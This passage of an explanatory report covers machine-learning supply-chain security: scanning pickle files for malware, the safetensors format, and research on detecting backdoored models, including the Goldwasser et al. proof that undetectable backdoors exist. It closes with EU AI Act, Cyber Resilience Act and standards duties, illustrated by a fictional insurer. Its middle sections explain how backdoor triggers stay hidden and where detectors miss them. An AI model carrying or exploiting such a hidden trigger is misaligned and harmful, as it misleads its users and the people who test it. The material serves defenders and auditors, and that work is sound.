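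Running the models seems to produce far fewer false alarms. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) ran 77,974 Hugging Face models and flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious. Nobody checked the other 77,951 by hand, so the number it missed is unknown. Ali and Case's tool caught five of the eight malicious models in their sample of 10,000. It takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, which would be practical for a hub.

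False alarms are easier for a buyer to handle than for a hub, because a buyer scans fewer files. An insurer that checks 50 files a year with the imaginary scanner would see a false alarm about once every two years and could investigate it properly. With PickleScan's 28.7% false-alarm rate, it would see about 14 a year if all the files were pickles.

### Formats that hold only numbers

An organisation can avoid most of this work by refusing pickle files. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* describes the simple layout of safetensors, the best-known alternative. The first eight bytes give the length of a header, which lists the name, shape and position of each table of numbers in the file. The numbers follow the header, and a program that loads the file copies them into memory. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so an import scanner has nothing to look for.

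The remaining risk from the file itself is a bug in the program that reads it. Trail of Bits (2023) audited the safetensors library for Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains open models, and found several missing checks. For example, the library did not compare the positions in the header with the actual size of the data. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the audit found no critical flaw that would let a file run code, and the developers fixed a gap that had allowed one file to be valid in two formats at once. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes a later 100-megabyte limit on the header, which stops a malformed file from using up a computer's memory. Hugging Face handed the project to the Linux Foundation in March 2026.

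Trail of Bits found that the tool for converting PyTorch files to safetensors could run malicious code. A converter has to read the old file first, so a company should convert unfamiliar models on an isolated machine that holds no passwords.

A safetensors file can also come with unsafe files. The fake Privacy Filter did its damage through a script that came with the model. *PickleBall* notes that publishers often leave the old pickle file in the repository after converting a model, and that people who fine-tune large models sometimes add a small pickle file of training settings. The buyer has to check the whole download, and delete or scan anything that can run code.

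Pickle seems to be becoming less common in new models. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 9.3% of the 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. *PickleBall*'s figure of about 45% covered popular repositories of any age in March 2025, and the two teams identified pickle files differently, so the gap overstates how quickly publishers are changing. Still, it is now reasonable to insist on safetensors for most new models.

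### Testing behaviour

Changing the format does nothing about a backdoor, because the poisoned weights are just numbers and safetensors will store them faithfully.

The insurer would begin by running the model on letters it has already sorted by hand. If the model sorts 10,000 ordinary letters without a serious mistake, the insurer can be 95% confident that serious mistakes affect fewer than about 0.03% of such letters (three divided by the number of tests), provided that the test letters resemble the ones that will arrive. The test gives no evidence about letters that an attacker has written to include a trigger.

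Guessing a backdoor's trigger is impractical if it could be any phrase. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 125 trillion possible three-token phrases, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take nearly 4,000 years. Testers can try likely triggers, such as company names, dates and odd symbols, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions.

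### Looking for a backdoor

The largest public effort to improve the detection of backdoored models was TrojAI, a research programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Research teams built detectors, and the organisers ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods.

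Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has clean and poisoned examples to compare. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the misbehaviour to find the trigger. For the insurer's model, the tester would search for a short phrase that sends almost any letter to one department, adjusting it step by step to strengthen the effect. The method needs much more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as the models grew larger.

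Clean models can set off false alarms in both kinds of detector. If nearly every training letter that mentioned a basement was a flood claim, a clean model might send any letter containing "basement" to the flood department. A search for triggers would find the word and raise an alarm, although nobody planted it. In nine of the first 12 rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were misclassified by at least half of the teams' best detectors. Testers also designed small patches to make traffic-sign models misclassify signs. After the testers excluded patches that had rediscovered a planted trigger, the rest worked about as well on clean models as on poisoned ones. Such a weakness is worth finding because an attacker could exploit it, but it is not evidence of sabotage.

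Reese and colleagues also conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor with certainty. A buyer who finds one should therefore discard the model rather than try to repair it. They are most pessimistic about large language models, for which they call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Several results from 2026 are more encouraging, at least for simple backdoors.

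Microsoft's scanner relies on the tendency of language models to memorise their training data, including poisoned examples. It makes the model generate text without any particular prompt, collects phrases that keep recurring, and checks whether any of them changes the model's output and internal activity in the way a trigger would. The tester needs the weights but not knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's aim. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. However, a scanner with a false-alarm rate of 20% would still pass 13 clean models in a row about one time in 18, so a hub would need a far larger test before relying on the scanner.

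The scanner is also designed mainly for triggers with fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated unprompted was related to the backdoor. The researchers did not run the rest of Microsoft's method, so the result casts doubt on one step but does not show that the whole scanner fails.

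Other researchers have found backdoor triggers using the weights alone. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranked every token in a model's vocabulary by a statistic computed from the weights. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. The two models had only around 360 million weights each, about a twentieth the size of the insurer's. The method was less reliable on eight models whose training had penalised the pattern it looks for. The trigger still ranked first in some parts of each of these models, but not overall.

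In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell poisoned LoRA adapters from clean ones. LoRA adapters are small add-on files that adjust a large model without replacing it. The classifier used 20 statistics from each adapter and made no mistakes on new adapters for three families of model. Because it learned from known poisoned examples, it might not recognise a very different kind of attack.

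A customer that never receives the weights cannot use any of these methods. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) evaluated a test that needs only the model's answers and feeds each one back to the model as the next question. The detection rate ranged from 0% to 7.0% across six backdoored models, even though 80% of the user messages in the training set contained the trigger.

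### Backdoors that no test can find

If some standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no improvement in testing will catch every backdoor. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their setting, a customer pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that puts each input into a category, as the insurer's does. The dishonest company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any input slightly and get the answer it wants.

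"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. Let D be any test that finishes in a feasible time and outputs 1 if it judges a model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if

|Pr[D(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[D(clean model) = 1]| is negligible,

which means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/nᶜ for every fixed c as the length n of the key grows. With a long enough key, the test is in practice as likely to accuse a clean model as a backdoored one.

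Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two situations. In one, the tester can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. The proof for this case covers any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security already does. The dishonest company adds a hidden check that treats small details of each input as a message and its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the company's chosen answer. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the clean model. To find an input on which the two models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature. Someone who could inspect the model's internals might still notice the check.

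In the other situation, the tester has everything, including the weights and the training data. The proof for this case covers only certain simple models, whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The company trains the model honestly but draws those numbers from a subtly patterned distribution. For one type of model, the proof assumes that a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is too hard for any computer to solve in practice. For the other, a simple neural network, it assumes that a sparse pattern hidden in random data is similarly hard to find. Most cryptographers believe the lattice assumption, but nobody has proved either one.

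The theorem does not contradict Khilar's 14 out of 14, because it shows that an attacker can build a backdoor that escapes all feasible tests, not that every backdoor does. It also assumes that the attacker controls the training. Larkfield's labelling contractor, who could only slip poisoned letters into the dataset, would have much less power. The proof for a tester who has the weights also does not extend to large language models trained in the usual way.

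The theorem matters most to a customer who distrusts the company that trained the model. Tests on the finished model cannot settle that doubt, so the customer needs evidence about the training itself. Even a complete rerun of the training might not be enough, since using the company's own random numbers would reproduce the backdoor. The random numbers would have to come from a source outside the company's control.

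### What "scanned, no findings" is worth

Suppose Larkfield sends the insurer a one-page report that reads "scanned, no findings". If a file scanner produced it, the insurer can conclude that the scanner found none of the patterns it looks for in the files it could read. To conclude this about its own copy, the insurer needs the hash of each scanned file, the scanner's name, version and settings, the scan date, and a list of any files the scanner could not read. ModelScan failed to analyse about a fifth of Qin and colleagues' collection, and a report might wrongly count such files as clean.

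In the example with a million files, one file in 10,000 was malicious before the scan, compared with about one in 198,000 among the files that passed. A clean result therefore made a file about 20 times less likely to be malicious. This rough estimate applies only to attackers who did not prepare for the scanner. If an attacker had first tested the file on the same tool, a clean result would be almost no evidence that the file was safe.

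If the weights are in safetensors and the download contains no scripts or other files that can run code, the insurer has much stronger reason to think the model is safe to load. It can confirm both conditions without relying on Larkfield's report by looking at the file list and opening the weights with an up-to-date safetensors library.

A clean file scan gives the insurer no reason to believe the model is free of backdoors. If Larkfield also ran a backdoor detector, the insurer should ask what kinds of backdoor the detector's makers tested it on, how many it missed and how large the models were. A clean result from Microsoft's scanner would be moderate evidence against a backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase, because the scanner missed five of 41. It would be much weaker evidence against a backdoor whose trigger depends on the subject of a letter.

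The remaining doubt matters more for models that are allowed to do more. ClaimSorter can only choose a department, so a backdoor could at worst misdirect letters, perhaps sending a fraudulent claim to a team that checks less carefully. The insurer could accept that risk and have staff recheck a random sample of letters. A backdoored agent that can run commands, like those in Hu and colleagues' experiments, could give an attacker control of the insurer's computers. The insurer should restrict which commands such an agent can run and which servers it can reach, even if the report shows no problems.

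## European law and technical standards

The European Union has made some of this evidence compulsory. Its AI Act requires the makers of certain AI systems to document their data, suppliers and tests, and to protect their models against poisoning. Most of these duties now start in December 2027 or August 2028. The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices, will require a software bill of materials (SBOM) from December 2027. Neither law explicitly requires a signed model file or a scan for backdoors. Technical standards are supposed to supply those details, but the European standard meant to cover poisoning under the AI Act is still a draft.

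### Who must produce evidence, and from when

The AI Act places most duties on the provider, the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, and fewer on the deployer, which uses the system. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, border control, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Annex I lists EU laws on machinery, medical devices, toys and other products, and an AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by those laws.

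ClaimSorter only sends letters to departments, so it probably belongs to neither group. Suppose Larkfield also plans PremiumGuide, a fictional product that reads health insurance applications and estimates what each applicant will cost. That is an Annex III use, with Larkfield as the provider and the insurer as the deployer. If the insurer sold PremiumGuide under its own name or changed it substantially, Article 25 would make the insurer the provider, with all of a provider's duties.

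The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original 2 August deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The timetable below gives the dates for both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act. Most of the AI Act dates appear in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

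| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act: documentation duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act: the Commission can enforce those duties; most transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 2 December 2026 | AI Act: new bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent |
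| 2 August 2027 | AI Act: documentation duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| **2 December 2027** | AI Act: high-risk rules for Annex III uses |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: all remaining duties, including the SBOM |
| **2 August 2028** | AI Act: high-risk rules for AI in Annex I products |

Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the high-risk rules will apply to a system in service before the new dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Larkfield therefore has a reason to release PremiumGuide in November 2027 instead of January 2028. It is unclear how long this exemption would last for a model that needs regular retraining, because retraining on fresh data might count as a significant design change.

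### The technical file

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before a high-risk system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. The table shows the parts that concern the supply chain, with entries that Larkfield might write.

| Annex IV requires | Larkfield's entry for PremiumGuide | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Any pre-trained systems or tools from other companies, and how the provider used or changed them | Tarn-7B, fine-tuned on insurance applications | Provenance |
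| Where the training data came from, how the provider obtained and selected it, and how it labelled and cleaned it | Applications from two insurers; an outside contractor added the labels | Provenance |
| Testing procedures and results, with dated and signed reports | Accuracy tests on 20,000 held-back applications, signed by the head of testing | Tests |
| Cybersecurity measures | Signature checks on base models; restricted access to training data | Mainly audit |
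| Changes over the system's lifetime | Version history with approvals | Audit |
| Harmonised standards applied, or a description of what the provider did instead | EN 18286 for quality management; own methods for security | Audit |

Annex IV covers all three kinds of evidence but leaves the form to the provider. It does not mention hashes, signatures or bills of materials. Larkfield could therefore write only "Tarn-7B", which would not have let it tell the clean March copy from the tampered June copy. A careful provider could add the G7's fields, but no rule requires this.

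The insurer has no right to see this file. Larkfield writes it for the authorities and for notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess some products before sale. Under Article 13 the insurer receives instructions for use, which must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that Larkfield tested. If the insurer wants the signed test reports, it has to ask for them in its contract.

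For insurance and most other Annex III uses, the provider checks its own compliance and signs a declaration, so no outsider has to read the file before PremiumGuide goes on sale. The provider must then keep the file for ten years in case a regulator asks for it. A provider that breaks its high-risk duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The Digital Omnibus also simplifies the documentation for small and some mid-sized companies, and Larkfield may well be one of them.

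The Act is more specific about logging while a system is in use. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the provider and deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If a backdoor sent some applicants to the wrong price band, these logs might show when it started. Six months may be too short, though. In the Tarn Labs case, the tampering happened in June and the announcement came in November, which would leave little time to retrieve the logs before they could be deleted.

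### Protection against poisoning

Article 15(5) of the Act deals directly with tampered models. High-risk systems must be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks such as data poisoning and model poisoning. The Act describes data poisoning as manipulation of the training dataset, and model poisoning as manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training".

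Larkfield's tampered copy of Tarn-7B is a clear case of model poisoning under this wording. A labelling contractor who slips poisoned applications into the dataset would probably be covered too, because the contractor had permission to handle the data but not to sabotage it.

The wording fits badly if Larkfield itself plants the backdoor, because a provider is not a third party to its own system. In Goldwasser and colleagues' proof, the attacker is the company that trains the model. An insurer that distrusts Larkfield would have to rely on other duties, such as the requirement that the technical file be accurate.

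Article 15(5) sets a goal without specifying a test, and no existing test could show that a provider has reached it. Detection research shows that a provider cannot prove a model contains no backdoor, so it can only show what it did to reduce the risk. The phrase "where appropriate" also gives a provider room to argue, for example, that a trigger search was too expensive for a small product. The missing standard matters mainly because regulators and courts will need some common measure of what is enough.

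### Agreements with suppliers

Larkfield cannot describe Tarn-7B's training data unless Tarn Labs tells it. Article 25(4) is meant to solve this by requiring a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies components, tools or services for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Larkfield would want the hash of each release, a summary of the data sources and a promise to warn it promptly of any break-in. The supplier can still protect its trade secrets.

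The paragraph exempts suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The volunteers behind a free Python library therefore have no obligation to Larkfield under it. Tarn Labs also publishes Tarn-7B under an open licence, but the model is probably general-purpose, so on a literal reading Tarn Labs needs a written agreement with Larkfield. It is hard to see how this would work when anyone can download the file without giving a name. An Apache licence sets conditions for using the model but does not oblige Tarn Labs to disclose how it was made.

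Enforcement against suppliers also looks weak. Article 99, which sets the Act's main fines, does not list Article 25 among the duties it covers, although member states can add penalties. The pressure will fall on Larkfield, which has to complete its technical file whether or not Tarn Labs responds. Larkfield could switch to a base model whose publisher provides documents, or record that the information is missing and test the model more heavily.

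### General-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, already have documentation duties. Article 53 requires four things:

- technical documentation for the authorities, who can ask for it at any time
- documentation for companies that build the model into their own systems
- a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- a public summary of the content used for training

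The documentation must cover the type and provenance of the training data and how the provider selected and cleaned it. Larkfield could have used this information to complete the blank dataset entries in its bill of materials, but the law requires only a general description, so Larkfield would not have received a list of files to check for a poisoned page.

Open models get a partial exemption here too. A provider that releases a model under a free licence, with its weights, architecture and usage information public, does not have to produce the documentation for authorities or for companies such as Larkfield. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. Tarn Labs therefore has no general duty to document its model for customers, but Article 25 requires it to help any customer that puts the model into a high-risk system. Larkfield should probably ask for that help before it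 builds a product on the model, because Tarn Labs may not reply.

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 also requires providers of these models to run and document adversarial tests, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. It therefore covers theft or alteration of the weights at the source, which Larkfield cannot prevent.

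The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. The office also opened a channel for companies that build on such a model to report its provider. Larkfield could use this channel if the maker of a closed model refused to send the required documents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

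No harmonised standard exists for general-purpose models, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked for one. European Parliament Research explains that the Commission instead points providers to a voluntary code of practice. Signing it is a practical way to show compliance, but does not create the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

### The draft standard on AI cybersecurity

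In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies that coordinate Europe's national standards organisations, for standards on high-risk systems. They missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended one in August 2025. By December 2026, the Official Journal had cited one AI Act standard, EN 18286 on quality management. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that following this standard creates a presumption of compliance with Article 17 only, which requires written procedures for matters such as testing, data management and record-keeping. A company that benefits from this presumption can therefore still have to show separately that its model resists poisoning.

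The planned standard for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, where "pr" marks a draft. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the version that went out for comment in May, sets a sequence of steps:

1. Describe the system's purpose, the assets that need protection and the conditions in which it runs.
2. Identify weaknesses specific to AI.
3. Identify the threats that could exploit them.
4. Decide which of the resulting risks matter and which the provider can accept.
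5. Choose and apply measures against them.
6. Test the system at defined points in its life, against set acceptance criteria.
7. Document each of these steps.

The draft defines model poisoning more broadly than the Act does, as intentional manipulation of a model's parameters, architecture, training process or pre-trained components. It mentions backdoors and degraded performance as results. The measures follow the five verbs of Article 15(5). The draft defines detection as identifying an actual or attempted attack during training, deployment or use. Control measures limit the consequences over time so that the system can keep running at an acceptable level of risk. The examples below show what the five goals could mean for Larkfield and are not wording from the draft.

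| Goal | What Larkfield could do about a poisoned base model |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Accept a copy of Tarn-7B only if Tarn Labs has signed it |
| Detect | Run backdoor detectors on the base model and again after fine-tuning |
| Respond | Warn the 79 affected customers and withdraw the affected versions |
| Resolve | Retrain from the clean March copy |
| Control | Limit what the model can do, and have staff recheck a sample of its results |

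Separate tests cover resistance to poisoning, misleading inputs and leaks of confidential data. The provider must also state how much it assumes an attacker knows. This is useful because a model that appears secure against outsiders can still be vulnerable to a former employee who has seen the training set.

The required records cover the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures, tests and instructions for use. They would be much more useful to an auditor than the single Annex IV entry on cybersecurity measures. The auditor could start from a threat such as a tampered Tarn-7B, find the measure Larkfield chose and look for the test that checked it, and would see if any of the three was missing.

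Where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", the draft lets the provider use another measure if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. This is fair, given that Reese and colleagues called traditional backdoor detection infeasible for large language models. But customers normally do not see that documentation, which weakens the draft as evidence. Two suppliers could both claim to follow the standard after one had searched for triggers and the other had explained why it did not. A buyer should ask for the list of alternative measures along with the claim.

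The other weakness of the draft is that it covers only AI-specific security. It describes conventional cybersecurity as still applicable but leaves it to other standards. The draft's main subject is an attack known mostly from laboratories, while most of the real harm so far has come from conventional attacks. A provider could follow prEN 18282 perfectly and remain exposed to attacks like those on LiteLLM, Ray and Hugging Face.

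The draft standard *prEN 18282*, excerpted on iTeh Standards' catalogue page, defines a "model deserialization attack" as one in which malicious code runs when someone loads or uses the model. Pickle malware fits this definition exactly. But the chapter on measures has no separate heading for such attacks, so providers will have to look for the relevant advice under other headings.

### Where the draft stands

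In May 2026 the draft went to enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. The Lithuanian Standards Board's *prEN 18282* (2026) gives 15 May to 14 July as the dates of the board's own consultation. CEN and CENELEC do not seem to have announced the result. In late July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, still listed the draft as under development, and in October European Parliament Research described every standard except EN 18286 as unfinished. iTeh Standards forecast publication on 12 January 2027, but did so before the enquiry closed.

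European standards normally go through a second, formal vote after the enquiry. To save time on the AI Act standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional rule in October 2025 that lets them skip this vote and publish at once if the enquiry result is positive. The committee then deals with comments in the next version. The Lithuanian page still shows a formal vote as the next stage for prEN 18282, so the shortcut may not apply. If it does, the first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

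After the standard is published, the Commission must still cite it in the Official Journal. The enquiry for EN 18286 was about to open in late October 2025, and the Commission cited that standard in October 2026. If prEN 18282 takes roughly as long, its citation would come around May 2027, leaving Larkfield about seven months to apply it before the high-risk rules start. A company that had already worked through the draft could manage this, but one that began with the final text would have little time, because poisoning tests may show that a model needs retraining.

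### ETSI's standard and the British code behind it

ETSI, a standards body best known for its work in telecommunications, adopted a European standard on AI security, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. The standard grew out of the Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, which the British government published as voluntary guidance in January 2025 and then took to ETSI. The standard's definition of an end-user still refers to "the voluntary Code".

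ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) contains 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models. It divides the work among developers, who create or adapt a model; system operators, who run it; and data custodians, who control the data. Larkfield would be the developer of PremiumGuide, and the insurer would be a system operator if it ran the product on its own machines. The standard separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"), which affects the evidence a company needs.

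| Subject | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Audit trail | An audit trail of the operation and life cycle of models, datasets and prompts | A log of changes to system prompts and other model settings |
| External components and providers | A check of AI-specific security risks before using an outside component; due diligence on outside providers | Making sure that outside providers follow the standard |
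| Poorly documented models | A written reason from the operator for using one; a risk assessment and protective measures from both operator and developer | |
| Public training data | A record of how the developer got the data, where it came from and how the model uses it | The address of each scraped page, with the date and time |
| Model files | Published hashes for components that others receive | |
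| Tests | Security tests before release; fresh evaluations of any released model that a company plans to use | Independent testers; sharing the results with operators |

These provisions are closer to the evidence that buyers ask for than anything in Annex IV. If the insurer ran PremiumGuide itself, it would need a written reason for using a product built on a base model whose training data Tarn Labs has not published. It would also have to show that reason to its end-users, who are its own staff. Larkfield, as the developer, would have to assess the risk and take protective measures, but the operator must justify the choice. The AI Act does not require deployers to give such a reason.

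ETSI's rule on public training data reflects its realistic expectation that developers will discover poisoned data after training, "if at all". A developer that has recorded the address and time of each scraped page can later check whether a page known to be poisoned went into its dataset. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, 250 documents were enough to poison a model, and such a record might be the only practical way to find them. Unfortunately, ETSI only recommends recording the address and time, so a general note such as "collected from the public web" would satisfy the requirement but be useless for the search.

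ETSI wants developers to release hashes so that others can verify the "authenticity" of a component, but a hash alone does not guarantee it. A hash on the download page would not have stopped the intruder at Tarn Labs. ETSI's provision does not require a signature, so a supplier that follows it should also sign its files or publish the hashes somewhere the download site's administrators cannot edit.

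National standards bodies had to adopt EN 304 223 by 30 September 2026 and withdraw any conflicting standard, but compliance with it is voluntary. The Official Journal has not cited it for the AI Act, so following it gives Larkfield no presumption of conformity with Article 15. For now, its main legal uses are as an example of good practice that Larkfield could describe in its technical file and as a text that a buyer can attach to a contract. ETSI has written another specification, TS 104 216, on how to assess whether a system meets the provisions. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates cover how a company manages AI, rather than whether a particular system meets those provisions.

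### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to "products with digital elements", meaning software and hardware that connect to a device or network and are supplied commercially in the EU. The law covers ClaimSorter if Larkfield sells it as software that insurers install. It applies whether or not an AI system is high-risk, so it will cover many suppliers that are not subject to the AI Act's stricter rules.

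Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are exploiting, and any severe incident that affects a product's security. They must:

1. send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of it
2. send a fuller notification within 72 hours
3. send a final report, within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability or within a month of the fuller notification for an incident

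The reports go to the national computer-security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. The duty covers products on sale before the law took full effect. The EU may still change the procedure. Arthur Cox reports that member states have agreed a position on simpler rules for reporting cyber incidents.

An attack like the one on LiteLLM, in which someone put credential-stealing code into a product, would be an easy case because the law treats the introduction of malicious code as a severe incident. The Tarn Labs case is harder. Larkfield would learn in November that three of its models came from a tampered file, but it would not know whether the tampering had survived fine-tuning or whether anyone had exploited it. A poisoned weights file might also contain no malicious code in the ordinary sense. Larkfield would be wise to report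 anyway, because an unnecessary report takes a few hours, while failing to make a required one can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover.

From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format. It must cover at least the product's top-level dependencies, the components it uses directly. Unlike CISA's 2026 elements, this minimum does not cover indirect dependencies, so it could miss a package like LiteLLM that another program had installed. The SBOM is part of the technical documentation, which authorities can request. Manufacturers do not have to publish it or give it to customers, so a buyer that wants a copy needs a contract term requiring one.

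It is uncertain whether the SBOM must list the model and whether a model counts as a product by itself. The law defines software as the part of an electronic information system that consists of computer code. A manufacturer could argue that the numbers in a safetensors file are data. A regulator might answer that the numbers determine what the system does and that a model has no use outside a computer. The manufacturer's argument is much weaker for a pickle file or a download that includes scripts. A free model that a university publishes outside any commercial activity would be exempt either way.

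Whether model weights legally count as software matters less when the model is inside a product, because Larkfield must assess the security of ClaimSorter as a whole and take care that outside components do not compromise it. A cloud function that Larkfield runs itself is part of the product if the product needs it to work. A language model that another company runs and Larkfield calls over the internet is probably not part of the product, since Larkfield neither designed it nor had it designed.

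Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a product that is also a high-risk AI system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it satisfies three conditions. The product must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, the manufacturer's handling of vulnerabilities must also comply, and the declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. Under the last condition, a company whose passwords and updates are in order must still address poisoning. Article 12 does not cover accuracy or robustness, which remain under the AI Act.

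This is a sensible arrangement for PremiumGuide because the Cyber Resilience Act covers the conventional security that prEN 18282 leaves out. The high-risk rules also start only nine days before the Cyber Resilience Act's remaining duties. But that Act's standards are incomplete too. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announces that the first one, on general principles, appeared on 18 November 2026 and that more than 30 others are in preparation. Banks that buy such products must follow further EU rules on their technology suppliers.

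### Was the delay justified?

Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) gives two practical reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. The standards were late, and several member states had not yet appointed the authorities and notified bodies that the Act depends on. Without a delay, companies would have had to meet requirements before the technical details were settled and, in some countries, before regulators were appointed.

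Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may check their own compliance only if they have applied harmonised standards or similar specifications from the Commission. Otherwise a notified body must assess the system. In August 2026 there were no such standards and too few notified bodies, so some lawful products could not have gone on sale.

The argument against the delay is that the standards were always optional. The text of Article 15(5) has been public since July 2024, and providers can comply using their own methods and describe them. ETSI's standard was available eight months before the original deadline. Delaying because of missed deadlines also rewards those who missed them, while companies that prepared on time gained nothing from their effort. The exemption for systems already in service makes this worse, because 16 more months of sales will add products that may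 never need a technical file. Uuk reports that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November to back full enforcement of the Act.

The way the standards are developed has also drawn complaints. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters to outsiders because the standards will largely determine what "appropriate" protection against poisoning means, and anyone who wants to read all of prEN 18282 has to buy it.

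The delay is easier to defend for Article 15(5) than for Article 11. Methods for testing language models for backdoors are immature, and a company that had guessed at the required method in 2026 might have had to repeat the work. But a company needs no European standard to record which base model it used, where the data came from and who approved the release. If it trains a model in 2026 without recording the dataset version, it cannot reliably reconstruct that information in December 2027, whereas it can still run a backdoor test then. The EU could have kept the documentation duty on its original date and postponed the rest, so that the records would exist even if enforcement was patchy at first.

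The high-risk rules will start in December 2027 even if prEN 18282 is late again, unless the EU changes the law a second time. The lack of a harmonised standard would be a weaker reason for another delay than it was in 2026, because companies will have had ETSI's requirements for two years and the draft standard for a year and a half.

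## Government guidance and purchasing rules in the United States and allied countries

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act. The federal government affects model suppliers mainly through its own purchasing. In January 2026 it stopped requiring software companies to sign a standard security statement before federal agencies could use their products. In October it published an order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek that requires many federal contractors to find out whether the products they supply contain any DeepSeek models. Most other official documents, including guidance from the security agencies of eight countries, are advice that a supplier may ignore unless a customer writes it into a contract.

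### Advice from eight countries

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published guidance on AI and machine-learning supply chains in October 2025. In March 2026 it worked with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States to expand it. The additions include advice to test outside data before bringing it into internal systems and to check that models still behave as expected (Australian Signals Directorate, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, 2026).

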